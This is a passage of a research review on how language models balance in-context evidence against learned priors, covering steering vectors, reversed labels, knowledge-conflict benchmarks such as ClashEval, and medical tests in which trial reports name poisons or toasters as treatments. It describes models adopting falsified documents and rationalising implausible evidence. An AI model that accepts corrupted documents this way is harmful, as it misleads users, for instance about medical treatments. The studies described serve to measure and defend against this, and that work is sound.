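Researchers can also introduce a belief without text by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. Li and colleagues made one from the average difference between a model's activity after coin-toss records with 75 percent heads and its activity after records with 25 percent heads. They then added it once near the end of a 16-toss record.

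In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this shifted the prediction about as much as a real change in the record would have. Sixteen new tosses then undid most of the shift, leaving at most 12 percent of it in Llama-3.1-8B and 24 percent in Qwen3-8B, whereas real records kept 42 and 43 percent of their influence. An equally long passage about a town library left the shift in place, so distance alone does not explain the loss.

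Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 34 to 61 percent of the installed shift compared with 29 percent from a real record. It is newer than the other two models and has a different architecture, but one model isn't enough to tell which of these matters.

The researchers could not install weight in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took the difference in activity between records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to the activity for a short record. The short record was still worth only 3 to 5 observations, against 17 for the long one. They suggest that the models keep no running count of their evidence and instead reconstruct its strength by rereading the text each time. A second experiment supports this indirectly. Hiding the first 48 outcomes of a 64-toss record from everything after the record cut the record's influence on the current prediction to 34 percent and its weight to 29 percent.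 Nobody has yet traced how the rereading would work inside the network.

A steering vector applied throughout the text acts more like a changed prior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models its effect as a fixed addition to the log-odds, which later evidence can outweigh but not remove. N examples in the prompt add evidence in proportion to N^(1−α). For a Bayesian with independent examples of equal strength, α would be 0. If α were 0.5, a model would need four times as many examples to get twice the evidence. The formula predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers to five sets of yes-or-no questions at steering strengths not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98.

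### Reversed labels

Models have much stronger expectations about words than about coins. In a reversed-label experiment, the prompt shows several film reviews, with the favourable ones labelled "negative" and the unfavourable ones "positive", then a new review for the model to label. The model's learned prior is that the two words have their usual meanings, and the examples are evidence that this prompt swaps them.

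Evidence from reversed labels accumulates quickly. If people who use the labels normally mislabel one example in ten, and people who reverse them are equally careful, each reversed example favours the reversed meaning by 9 to 1. Eight of them favour it by about 43 million to 1. The right answer is less clear if the prompt also contains a plain instruction to classify sentiment, because the reversed labels might then be a mistake.

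In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class and scored the answers by the labels' usual meanings. When every label in the examples was reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. Following the reversed labels completely would have lowered it to about 10 percent. Smaller models barely changed their answers. Size does not fully explain the difference, because the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to chance.

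Instruction tuning weakened the ability to follow reversed labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, but that of its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored this ability.

More recent work finds the same tendency at much smaller sizes. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave four Qwen3 base models twelve examples, once with normal labels and once with the labels swapped. Half the sum of the two resulting margins measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the words' usual meaning. All figures are in nats:

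| Model size | Pull of the examples | Pull of the usual meaning | Margin for the swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

The larger models had stronger priors, but the influence of the examples grew faster with model size. The 8-billion-parameter model favoured the swapped label by nearly 3 to 1. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning made both the priors and the influence of the examples about 2.5 times as strong and hardly changed their ratio, so it may not generally cause the weakening that Wei and colleagues saw.

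*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It tests eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concludes that a few examples can't override what labels mean. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But no model could score above zero, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its reversed version, which are never the same.

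In the same study, a single reversed example barely lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. After eight, the model followed the reversed labels on about 52 percent of film reviews, even though the prompt also told it to classify their sentiment. It seems to have been partway through switching to the reversed labels, but the study stopped at eight examples and can't show whether the model would have switched completely.

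It is still unclear whether more examples would fully overcome a model's priors. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that predictions on reversed labels rose well above chance but then levelled off, and stayed less certain than predictions on normal labels. A Bayesian reasoner would keep updating as consistent examples accumulated. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), by contrast, a Mistral model detecting illicit advertising did poorly on reversed labels when it had few examples, but with more examples it eventually matched its performance on normal labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports severe difficulty on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" reversed, and much better results after fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

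### When examples pull too hard

A model that readily follows reversed labels will also follow mistaken ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reversed a growing share of the labels in 16 examples and found that larger models were more easily misled.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a more extreme case in six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt contained eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12 percent or lower in every model, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the examples had balanced labels. When the example labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the four models tested gave "dog" a probability below 0.2 percent.

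Liu treats the nonsense-word result as evidence against the Bayesian account of in-context learning, but that doesn't seem to follow, because a reader who sees eight animals labelled with nonsense words could reasonably infer that the ninth needs one too. The "cat" result could also be partly rational. If labels were normally half "cat" and half "dog", eight "cat" labels would favour the rule "always answer cat" by 256 to 1. A single "dog" among the eight would rule it out, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy did rise from 0 to 42 percent when one label changed. But 42 percent is poor for a task the model handles well with no examples, so the seven remaining "cat" labels probably had too much influence.

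### From coins to richer beliefs

The comparison between records and summaries is the coin result most likely to matter in other settings. A record and its summary contain the same evidence, so a model that weights them differently is making a mistake, whatever its prior. An assistant that replaces a long history with a short summary could make the same mistake, and the table gives no reason to expect the error to go in a consistent direction.

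The numbers apply much less readily to other tasks. In these tasks, the prompt usually makes clear that there is one unknown quantity and that each toss is separate evidence about it. A photograph of a five-legged dog might show a rare animal, might be edited, or might include a second dog's leg, and the viewer has to think of those possibilities before weighing them. Nobody can say how many photographs a model's belief that dogs have four legs should count as. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to problems with many interacting unknowns.

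The film task in *BayesBench* adds one such complication. The models had to infer which of four types a viewer belonged to and then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying the type but not reliably better at predicting ratings. The Bayesian benchmark had more detailed information about each type than the models did, so some shortfall was inevitable. Even so, a model that infers a hidden fact correctly may fail to use it in the next step, and a coin task with questions only about the coin would not reveal that failure.

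## Experiments with documents that contradict what the model learned

Researchers can also test whether a learned prior overrides evidence by writing a passage that contradicts something a model has learned and seeing which answer the model gives. Many of the figures published on context-memory conflict since 2021 come from this design. The results range from models often ignoring the passage to almost always following it.

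### One swapped name

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of this experiment. One item asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage reports the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, and the model answers "Germany". A program then replaces every "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan", leaving the rest unchanged, and asks again. An answer of "Taiwan" would show that the model had used the passage, but it still answers "Germany". That answer must come from its weights, because the word is no longer in the passage.

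Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. For the main tests, they took each replacement from the answers to other questions and matched its type, so that a person replaced a person and a date replaced a date. They summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

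The ratio leaves out the many answers that matched neither the original answer nor the one in the altered passage. For example, when the altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird" instead of "Chile" or the original answer, "the crazy chicken".

The main model was T5, a Google language model that the researchers trained to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. A version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, kept the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, depending on the test set. A version trained on news questions kept it up to 75 percent of the time. For the Natural Questions version, the memorisation ratio was 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had also appeared in training, and 1.5 percent on those whose answers had not. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size,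 from under 15 percent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent at 11 billion.

Some of this resistance was sensible. When the program replaced a date or number with the name of a person, place or organisation, the model kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on familiar questions.

### Why later studies seemed to disagree

A year later, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) tested a T5-based system that reads up to 100 passages at once. They replaced the answer with a different one in every passage that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the memorisation ratio was only 3.6 percent, compared with the 27 percent they quote from Longpre and colleagues.

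Other results in the same study suggest that training on a hundred passages, more than seeing a hundred at test time, reduces the model's reliance on memory. A system trained on 100 passages and then given just one had a ratio of 1.5 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for a system trained on one passage. On a second question set, TriviaQA, the number of passages at test time mattered somewhat more. The ratio was 34.8 percent after training on one passage. After training on 100, it was 13.3 percent with one passage at test time and 8.5 percent with all 100.

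The likely reason is how often the passages contained the answer. A single retrieved passage contained it for about 49 percent of the Natural Questions items, and a hundred passages contained it for about 89 percent. A model learns to copy from its passages if they nearly always contain the answer, and to fall back on memory if they often don't. Longpre and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained T5 on less relevant passages. Reliance on memory may therefore partly reflect a learned estimate of how reliable passages are, which suited the training data even if not the altered test.

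A system that copies its answer from a passage can also misread the passage, in the sense used earlier. Chen and colleagues took passages such as one reporting that the 1995 Buffalo Bills won their division, and changed the verb to "did not win". Even when they had negated every sentence containing the answer, the system gave that answer 71 percent of the time.

The model's memory still affected its answers when passages disagreed. When the answer was replaced in half of the relevant passages, the system gave the original answer 52 percent of the time and the substitute 25 percent. On TriviaQA, it gave the original 59 percent of the time and the substitute 15 percent.

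*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the Xie group cited in the theory section) tested large language models with fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. When such a passage was the only evidence, the models usually gave the answer it supported. When they were also given a passage that agreed with what they had learned, they tended to follow that one.

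Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, says that models accept a single fluent passage about 96 percent of the time, whereas Longpre's models ignored the passage 47 percent of the time. The second figure is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' summary of Longpre's result, 47 percent of answers followed the passage, 17 percent kept the original answer, and about twice as many, 36 percent, matched neither. The 96 percent figure is second-hand and comes from the same comparison, so it is safer to treat it as approximate.

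Fluency seems to explain part of the difference. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, gave 31 open models either a one-sentence false claim or a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating it. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer than the single sentence did, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. That effect is large, but much of the difference could still come from the models themselves, since Longpre's were small, specially trained readers and the later ones were general-purpose.

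### ClashEval and the two directions of error

If every altered passage is false, a model can avoid being misled by ignoring what it reads. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also included cases in which the document is right and the model is wrong. It is the main early measurement of both errors, accepting a false document and rejecting a correct one, in the same models.

The test has 1,294 questions on drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each model answers every question once without a document and again with one, which may be intact or altered. The alterations vary in size. Most numbers are multiplied by one of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and years are shifted by 20 to 100 in either direction. Names and places each have a slight, a significant and a comical alteration. For example, "Bob Green" becomes "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

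The table shows what the models did when exactly one source was right, in percent. Answers that matched neither source make up the rest.

| Model | Model right, document wrong: keeps its answer | Model right, document wrong: adopts the error | Model wrong, document right: keeps its error | Model wrong, document right: adopts the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 90.1 |
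| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 5.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 7.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 4.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 4.1 | 79.3 |

Wu and colleagues' main finding, that models abandon correct answers for a document's incorrect ones over 60 percent of the time, holds for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but Claude Opus adopted the error about half as often. Every model made the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer when the document was correct, in only 4 to 7 percent of cases. On this test, then, models erred far more often by trusting the document than by trusting their priors.

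ClashEval, like Huang and colleagues' test, contains more wrong documents than a model would normally encounter. The threshold formula from the theory section gives a rough estimate of when trusting documents improves accuracy. GPT-4o answered 46.7 percent of the questions correctly unaided and 94.1 percent with a correct document. With a wrong document it would get about 15 percent, since it kept roughly a third of the answers it had right unaided. At those rates, trusting documents improves its accuracy if more than about 40 percent of them are correct. A policy of trusting documents that looks gullible on ClashEval could therefore work quite well with a decent search engine.

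In the graded alterations, the models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth, which shows that they were not simply copying. A good reasoner would do the same, since a tenfold error in a dose is easier to spot than a 20 percent one. At the same level of distortion, Claude Opus adopted false values 30 percent less often than GPT-4o.

The three models that expose their probabilities also adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their unaided answer. A ten-point rise in the probability of the unaided answer lowered adoption by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the topic. Confidence should reduce adoption, but the effect seems weak. Even at the steepest slope, a model that was 90 percent sure of its unaided answer would adopt the document's answer only 18 points less often than one that was 50 percent sure, although the odds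 it gave its unaided answer were nine times higher.

Wu and colleagues used this confidence to choose between the two answers. They ranked each answer's probability among answers of the same kind, unaided or document-based, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. The share of scored cases in which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4 to 10.7 percent, but the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent. The correction raised accuracy partly because wrong documents were so common in the test.

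Adding four related documents made models less likely to follow the altered one. GPT-4o's adoption of errors dropped from 58 to 38 percent, while its adoption of corrections barely changed. Claude Opus's adoption of errors fell less, from 29 to 24 percent, and its adoption of corrections fell from 90 to 78 percent.

### The same conflict under different instructions

*Task Matters* tests how far the right source depends on the task by putting the same conflict into tasks with different instructions. One question is about the most common occupation in a village called Kodimunai. The model's learned answer is fishing, but the passage describes residents who work in computing, medicine and trading. The model should choose the professions if it must use only the passage, and fishing if it must ignore the passage. Other tasks require the model to give both answers or just to copy out the relevant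 sentence.

The researchers counted an answer as a model's belief only if it accepted that answer and rejected the alternative under several wordings. The plausible contradictions were documented alternative answers from existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones, and it also wrote explanations to make some of the plausible passages more persuasive. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-14B, in percent correct:

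| Instruction | Passage agrees with belief | Plausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Use only your own knowledge | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Whether the model was supposed to answer from the passage or from its prior, the other source interfered, and this happened on the same facts. An explanation nearly fixed the problem when the model was supposed to use the passage, but made it far worse when the model was supposed to use its prior. A developer who tested only the passage task would have concluded that the explanation helped.

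The same problem appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the largest model in the study. When told to use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7 percent with one that plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8 percent with one that implausibly contradicted it. When told to use only the passage, its score fell by about 31 points if the passage was implausible. Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge had little effect on copying.

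The own-knowledge scores need careful interpretation because the test counts a model's earlier belief as the correct answer. The plausible contradictions were answers that some real source supports, so a model that reads one may no longer hold its earlier belief. To ignore the passage as instructed, it would then have to report what it would have thought without reading it, which people also find hard. The drop in scores still shows that the instruction failed, but not that the model replaced a true belief with a false one.

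Conflict can also distort scoring when another model marks the replies. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and the reference answer to the question was that home treatment is possible. The answering model repeated the passage's advice and agreed that home treatment can work. GPT-4o, the judge, marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the reply with the reference answer. On a sample of 50 replies, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.79 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.90 between the human markers.

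### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata tries to reconcile the older results by sorting experiments into three situations, which he calls regimes. In the first, the model sees a document and a question, and the quality of the document should matter most. In the second, the model has already committed to an answer before it sees the document, and the outcome depends on how well it learned the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use, and they should determine the outcome.

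He tested five models on 450 questions about people and creative works, such as who directed a given film. The number of Wikipedia page views served as a measure of how famous each subject was. The false document was a single sentence naming someone or something else of the same type. In the commitment condition, the model's own unaided answer appeared as an earlier turn of the conversation, and the next message announced that a new source disagreed. The last column below comes from 100 of the questions, with a warning that the document might contain errors. All figures are the percentage of answers that followed the false document:

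| Model | Document alone, obscure | Document alone, famous | After committing, obscure | After committing, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

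The instructions had a larger effect than anything else in the study. All five models followed the document every time when the instructions told them to use only the document. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2 percent of the time when the prompt reported the model's earlier answer, but only 84.0 percent of the time when that answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation.

The results clearly show that the set-up changes the outcome, but they support the explanation less strongly. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct belief for the document to displace. When the prompt merely reported the earlier answer, Llama sensibly followed the document more often if that answer was wrong (83 percent) than if it was right (57 percent). The other four models showed no reliable difference between the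 two cases.

The commitment condition also does not distinguish between two reasons a model may resist, which are that it knows the fact and that it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. The study has no control in which an earlier turn contains an answer the model does not believe, which could separate the two. The greater resistance on famous subjects suggests that knowledge plays some part.

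The experiment also did not vary document quality, which is supposed to decide the outcome when a document appears alone. The framework attributes the results of Chen's study to many passages overwhelming memory. That explanation fits poorly with the finding that a system trained on 100 passages rarely used its memory even when it saw only one passage. The paper's text also contradicts its own table in places. Its warning that GPT-5.5 follows false documents 94.6 percent of the time on well-known facts uses the figure for obscure facts. The figure for well-known facts is 71.0 percent.

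### What predicts which source wins

Fouilhé and colleagues looked for predictors across 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their basic prompt, taken from an earlier study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for Poland's capital. They used 47,299 combinations of country and false capital, as well as questions on athletes, books, companies and languages.

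Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size rank and memorisation rank. This agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found in T5, but the reason may simply be that many small models had not learned the facts. The smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name any of the book authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no memorised answer to give in place of the false one.

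Memorised capitals were harder to override for familiar countries in 17 of the 31 models. This effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they had seen enough text to learn even rare capitals well. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. On average, it lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

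The wording of the question mattered more than any of these. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital with the basic prompt, but it did so 95 percent of the time when an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question. The false statement was identical in both prompts. The model may have been responding to an instruction implied by the wording, much as the models in *Task Matters* responded to an explicit one. A statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, whereas "of course" introduces something everybody knows.

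When the false statement was repeated once, every Pythia model gave the false capital in 85 to 97 percent of cases, although the repetition added no evidence. Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29 to 93 percent in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B. All these tests used plain text without chat formatting and limited answers to ten tokens, so models that normally reason before answering could not do so. A model's behavior with one prompt therefore does not reliably predict its behavior with another.

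The apparent source of a claim has a smaller but more consistent effect. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the coin-toss experiments, tested 27 models on common-sense and arithmetic questions. They used fixed templates to attribute assertions to either a user or a document. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. This agrees with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models discount their priors more for tool results than for users' sentences.

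Post-training strengthened the preference for documents over users. In the Llama family, the ratio of the user's influence to the document's fell from 1.19 to 0.85. The models were not good at telling correct assertions from wrong ones, whether they came from the user or a document. They adopted a correct assertion in 78 to 90 percent of cases on average when their original answer was wrong, but they kept a correct original answer against a wrong assertion in only 31 to 41 percent.

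A correct document raised the odds of a right answer less when the model could work out the answer itself. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3-8B solved half of the arithmetic questions unaided, and a correct document multiplied its odds of a right answer by about 16. With thinking, it solved 95 percent, and the document multiplied the odds by only 3.4. The model can rederive the answer to an arithmetic question, unlike the name of a film's director.

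### Facts that change

Augenstein describes experiments in which her group compared static facts, temporal facts that change over time and disputable facts that depend on a point of view. Altered passages influenced models more on facts that never or seldom change than on facts that change often. A fact's changeability predicted resistance better than the popularity of its subject did. Documents ought to have the most influence on facts that change, because a recent report naming a new prime minister is quite likely to be right, while a report that Poland has a new capital is probably a mistake.

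The cause of this effect is not settled. Training text contains several versions of a fact that has changed, so a model may have learned conflicting answers, and another version in the prompt may have little influence. Part of the effect could also come from the measure, which tracks how much a passage shifts the model's probabilities across all its answers. If a model already divides its probability among several prime ministers, a document naming one of them shifts those probabilities less than a document that moves its answer from Warsaw to London, even if the model's answer follows the document in both cases.

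The correlation is also modest. Jeripity Venkata quotes it as −0.27 for changeability, against −0.10 for popularity. In his own data, the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not predict resistance. But most of his questions concerned fixed facts about films and books, and he counted edits to the whole entry instead of to the specific fact. His result is therefore weak evidence about facts that change, such as who is prime minister.

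### Did the user want the passage followed?

Someone who supplies a passage and asks a question about it may only want to know what it says. In that case "Taiwan" is the right answer, and a model that gives it has not been misled. Longpre and colleagues scored "Taiwan" as correct and "Germany" as a failure, but ClashEval's rules would reverse those scores. A test with one false passage and no stated purpose can't show which scoring is right.

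ClashEval's graded alterations indicate that the models were judging whether the document was true, at least some of the time. Both the size of the distortion and the models' own confidence affected how often they followed the document, which should not have happened if they had treated the task purely as a reading exercise. When Wu and colleagues changed the prompt to encourage reasonable judgement instead of demanding literal adherence to the document, the model followed the document less often and its confidence had a larger effect. The models in the main results therefore probably adopted some of the altered answers because the prompt told them to.

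Paired instructions are more informative because they specify which source the user wants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed nearly every false sentence when the sentence appeared alone, but only 7.6 percent when told to use its own knowledge. It still had the knowledge, and by default it treated the question as being about the document. The same seems true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This doesn't explain why DeepSeek V3 followed the document 70.8 percent of the time against explicit instructions, or why GPT-5.2 fell to 33.7 percent in *Task Matters*. The two GPT results differ partly because GPT-5.5 saw one sentence naming a randomly chosen alternative, with a warning about errors, while GPT-5.2 read whole passages supporting an answer that real sources give.

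Instructions of this kind test what a model can do when the user says which source to trust, but most users don't say. Testing the more usual case would require a prompt that asks for the true answer without naming a source, and documents that are correct at a known rate. ClashEval comes close because it includes both correct and incorrect documents and measures how often models reject the former or accept the latter. However, its standard prompt doesn't specify whether the user wants the true answer or the document's answer.

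A model could also avoid the problem by giving both answers, Taiwan according to the passage and Germany in fact. In a similar task, *Task Matters* gave models two conflicting passages and told them to reflect all of the contexts, even if the result was contradictory. When both answers were plausible, the five open models selected exactly the two correct options in only 0.2 to 10.2 percent of cases.

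## Tests in medicine and on climate questions

A model that summarises clinical trials can do harm by reporting what it learned about a drug in training when the trial it was given found something else, or by repeating a corrupted finding that its training should have led it to question. Tests with medical and climate material can catch both errors on subjects that models learned a lot about in training, which coin-toss tests can't do. But nobody can calculate how far a trial report or a user's objection should move an answer, so most of these tests use extreme cases where the right response is supposed to be, but isn't always, obvious.

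### Reading the abstract or recognising the trial

A model may label a famous cancer trial a success because the abstract reports that result or because the trial appeared many times in its training data. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tried to separate these explanations by removing parts of the text and then reversing the result.

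The test covered 250 randomised trials of cancer treatments, published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial had a single primary endpoint, the outcome researchers choose in advance to measure success. Of the 250 trials, 146 met their endpoint ("positive") and 104 did not ("negative"). Three models had to give a one-word verdict on each trial. Some prompts contained only the paper's title or only its DOI, a permanent identifier. For others, Windisch rewrote the sentences about the primary endpoint to give the opposite result and changed as little else as possible. The final condition added the real DOI to the rewritten text.

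These are the accuracy figures in percent. In the last two rows, the reversed result counts as the right answer:

| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Title and reversed abstract | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Title, reversed abstract and real DOI | 99 | 97 | 95 |

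The models got more information from the DOI than is suggested by comparing their scores with the 58 percent that always answering "positive" would earn. With only the DOI, GPT-5.2 called 76 percent of the successful trials positive but only 45 percent of the failed ones. The two rates would be about equal if the DOI had given it no information. The rates were 55 and 25 percent for Gemini and 63 and 37 percent for Claude.

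The DOI alone still gave GPT-5.2 only weak information about whether a trial had succeeded. A "positive" answer favoured success by about 1.7 to 1, compared with about 24 to 1 when the model read the abstract. Even this information may not have come from remembering the trial, because a DOI can reveal the publisher, journal family and year, and prestigious journals lean slightly towards publishing successes. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials to test whether the model was relying on memory.

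The titles are better evidence of prior knowledge. Only 13 of the 250 titles needed editing when the result was reversed, so few of them can have stated the outcome outright. A model that got those 13 right and answered "positive" to everything else would score about 61 percent, but the models scored 79 to 88 percent. Some of the difference may come from hints in the wording. The rest probably comes from information learned in training, either about the trial itself or just about the drug later becoming a standard treatment.

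Given that knowledge, the reversed abstracts conflicted with the models' priors, and the models nearly always followed the abstract. Adding the DOI made little difference, perhaps because the title already identified the trial. With the DOI, Gemini misjudged about four more of the 104 failed trials that Windisch had rewritten as successes, and Claude about two more. Claude had misjudged about eight of them without it. Its prior may explain those eight errors, but so may the edited text, because the secondary outcomes mostly stayed the same and disappointing ones could make a claimed success look doubtful.

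GPT-5.2 did better on the reversed abstracts than on the real ones, which suggests that the edits changed more than the result. Real abstracts don't always say which endpoint was primary, and a rewritten sentence may state the outcome more plainly. The evidence in this test was therefore probably clearer than the evidence in ordinary papers. The test shows that current models can follow a plainly stated finding that contradicts what they know, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so when the finding has to be pieced together from survival curves and confidence intervals.

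### Trials of poisons and toasters

Following the abstract is the right behaviour when a model is helping someone compile a review of published trials. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) asked whether this behaviour has any limit. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions that experts had answered in Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of the medical evidence. A typical question is whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. Each question comes with reports of randomised trials, about two on average.

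Mo and colleagues then used GPT-5-mini to replace the treatment throughout the question and the reports. The replacement was an invented word such as "blirbex", a real treatment usually used for something else, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the poison items, which left 809 altered items.

The paper tested nine models, which it calls frontier models, but five have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the two proprietary ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, are the cheaper versions in their families. The other two are Llama models, one with 405 billion parameters. Each model answered with and without the trial reports, either by choosing "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain" or in free text, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted into the same four categories.

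Without the reports, models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the strange treatments. With them, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, and it made little difference whether the treatment was a made-up word or a poison. Telling the model that it was an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer had no effect. A sceptical prompt, which told models to question the plausibility of claims and lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible, did somewhat better. Even so, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points, on average, when a strange treatment replaced the real one. Neither model size nor extra training on medical text helped.

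Without the reports, the models' written reasoning often showed some awareness that an everyday object was a strange treatment, in many cases more than 80 percent of the time. That awareness fell sharply when the reports were included. On poisons, up to 80 percent of the replies with evidence showed no sign of it. These figures may slightly understate awareness, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged this and, in a check, found only 14 of the 19 replies in which human markers saw an indirect sign of doubt.

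Some models noticed the problem and explained it away. In one case the treatment was a SIM card, and the model suggested that this might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Models rarely objected outright, although one pointed out that cocaine would not be part of HIV therapy and questioned whether the article was reliable. The rationalisations resemble the results on logic puzzles in Kawada and Kellis's study, where models adopted answers they had rejected when asked to judge them.

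Mo and colleagues also tracked the word "toaster" through one set of reports inside Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a probe to tell everyday objects from treatments, and after about six mentions of the toaster, the probe classified it as a treatment. Random sentences from medical trials with "toaster" inserted did not have this effect. Mo and colleagues describe the change as a rapid loss of the model's information about toasters. A milder reading seems to deserve equal attention. A word's internal representation also reflects its role in the passage, and in these reports the toaster serves as a treatment. A model could represent that role without losing its information about toasters. The experiment covers one word in one small model, so it can't settle which reading is right.

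### What should a model do with a trial of mustard gas?

If the question is what is true, Bayes' rule gives a fairly clear reason to doubt the trial reports, however well they describe their methods. The reports have at least two possible explanations. Researchers may really have tested the substance, or somebody may have changed the text. If one document in 100,000 has had a word swapped and one real trial in a billion injects patients with a bowling ball, then a report of such a trial is about 10,000 times more likely to come from a swap than from a real trial.

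The same reasoning doesn't apply to all four kinds of replacement. An invented word could be the name of a new drug, so a model that follows the evidence on "blirbex" is behaving sensibly. A known drug can turn out to work for a second disease. Some poisons are also medicines. Doctors treat one form of leukaemia with arsenic trioxide, and heroin (diamorphine) is a prescribed painkiller in Britain. Mo and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding "toxic dose" to the names of substances with a life-threatening overdose, but a model that rejected all evidence that a poison can help patients would still be wrong about some real trials.

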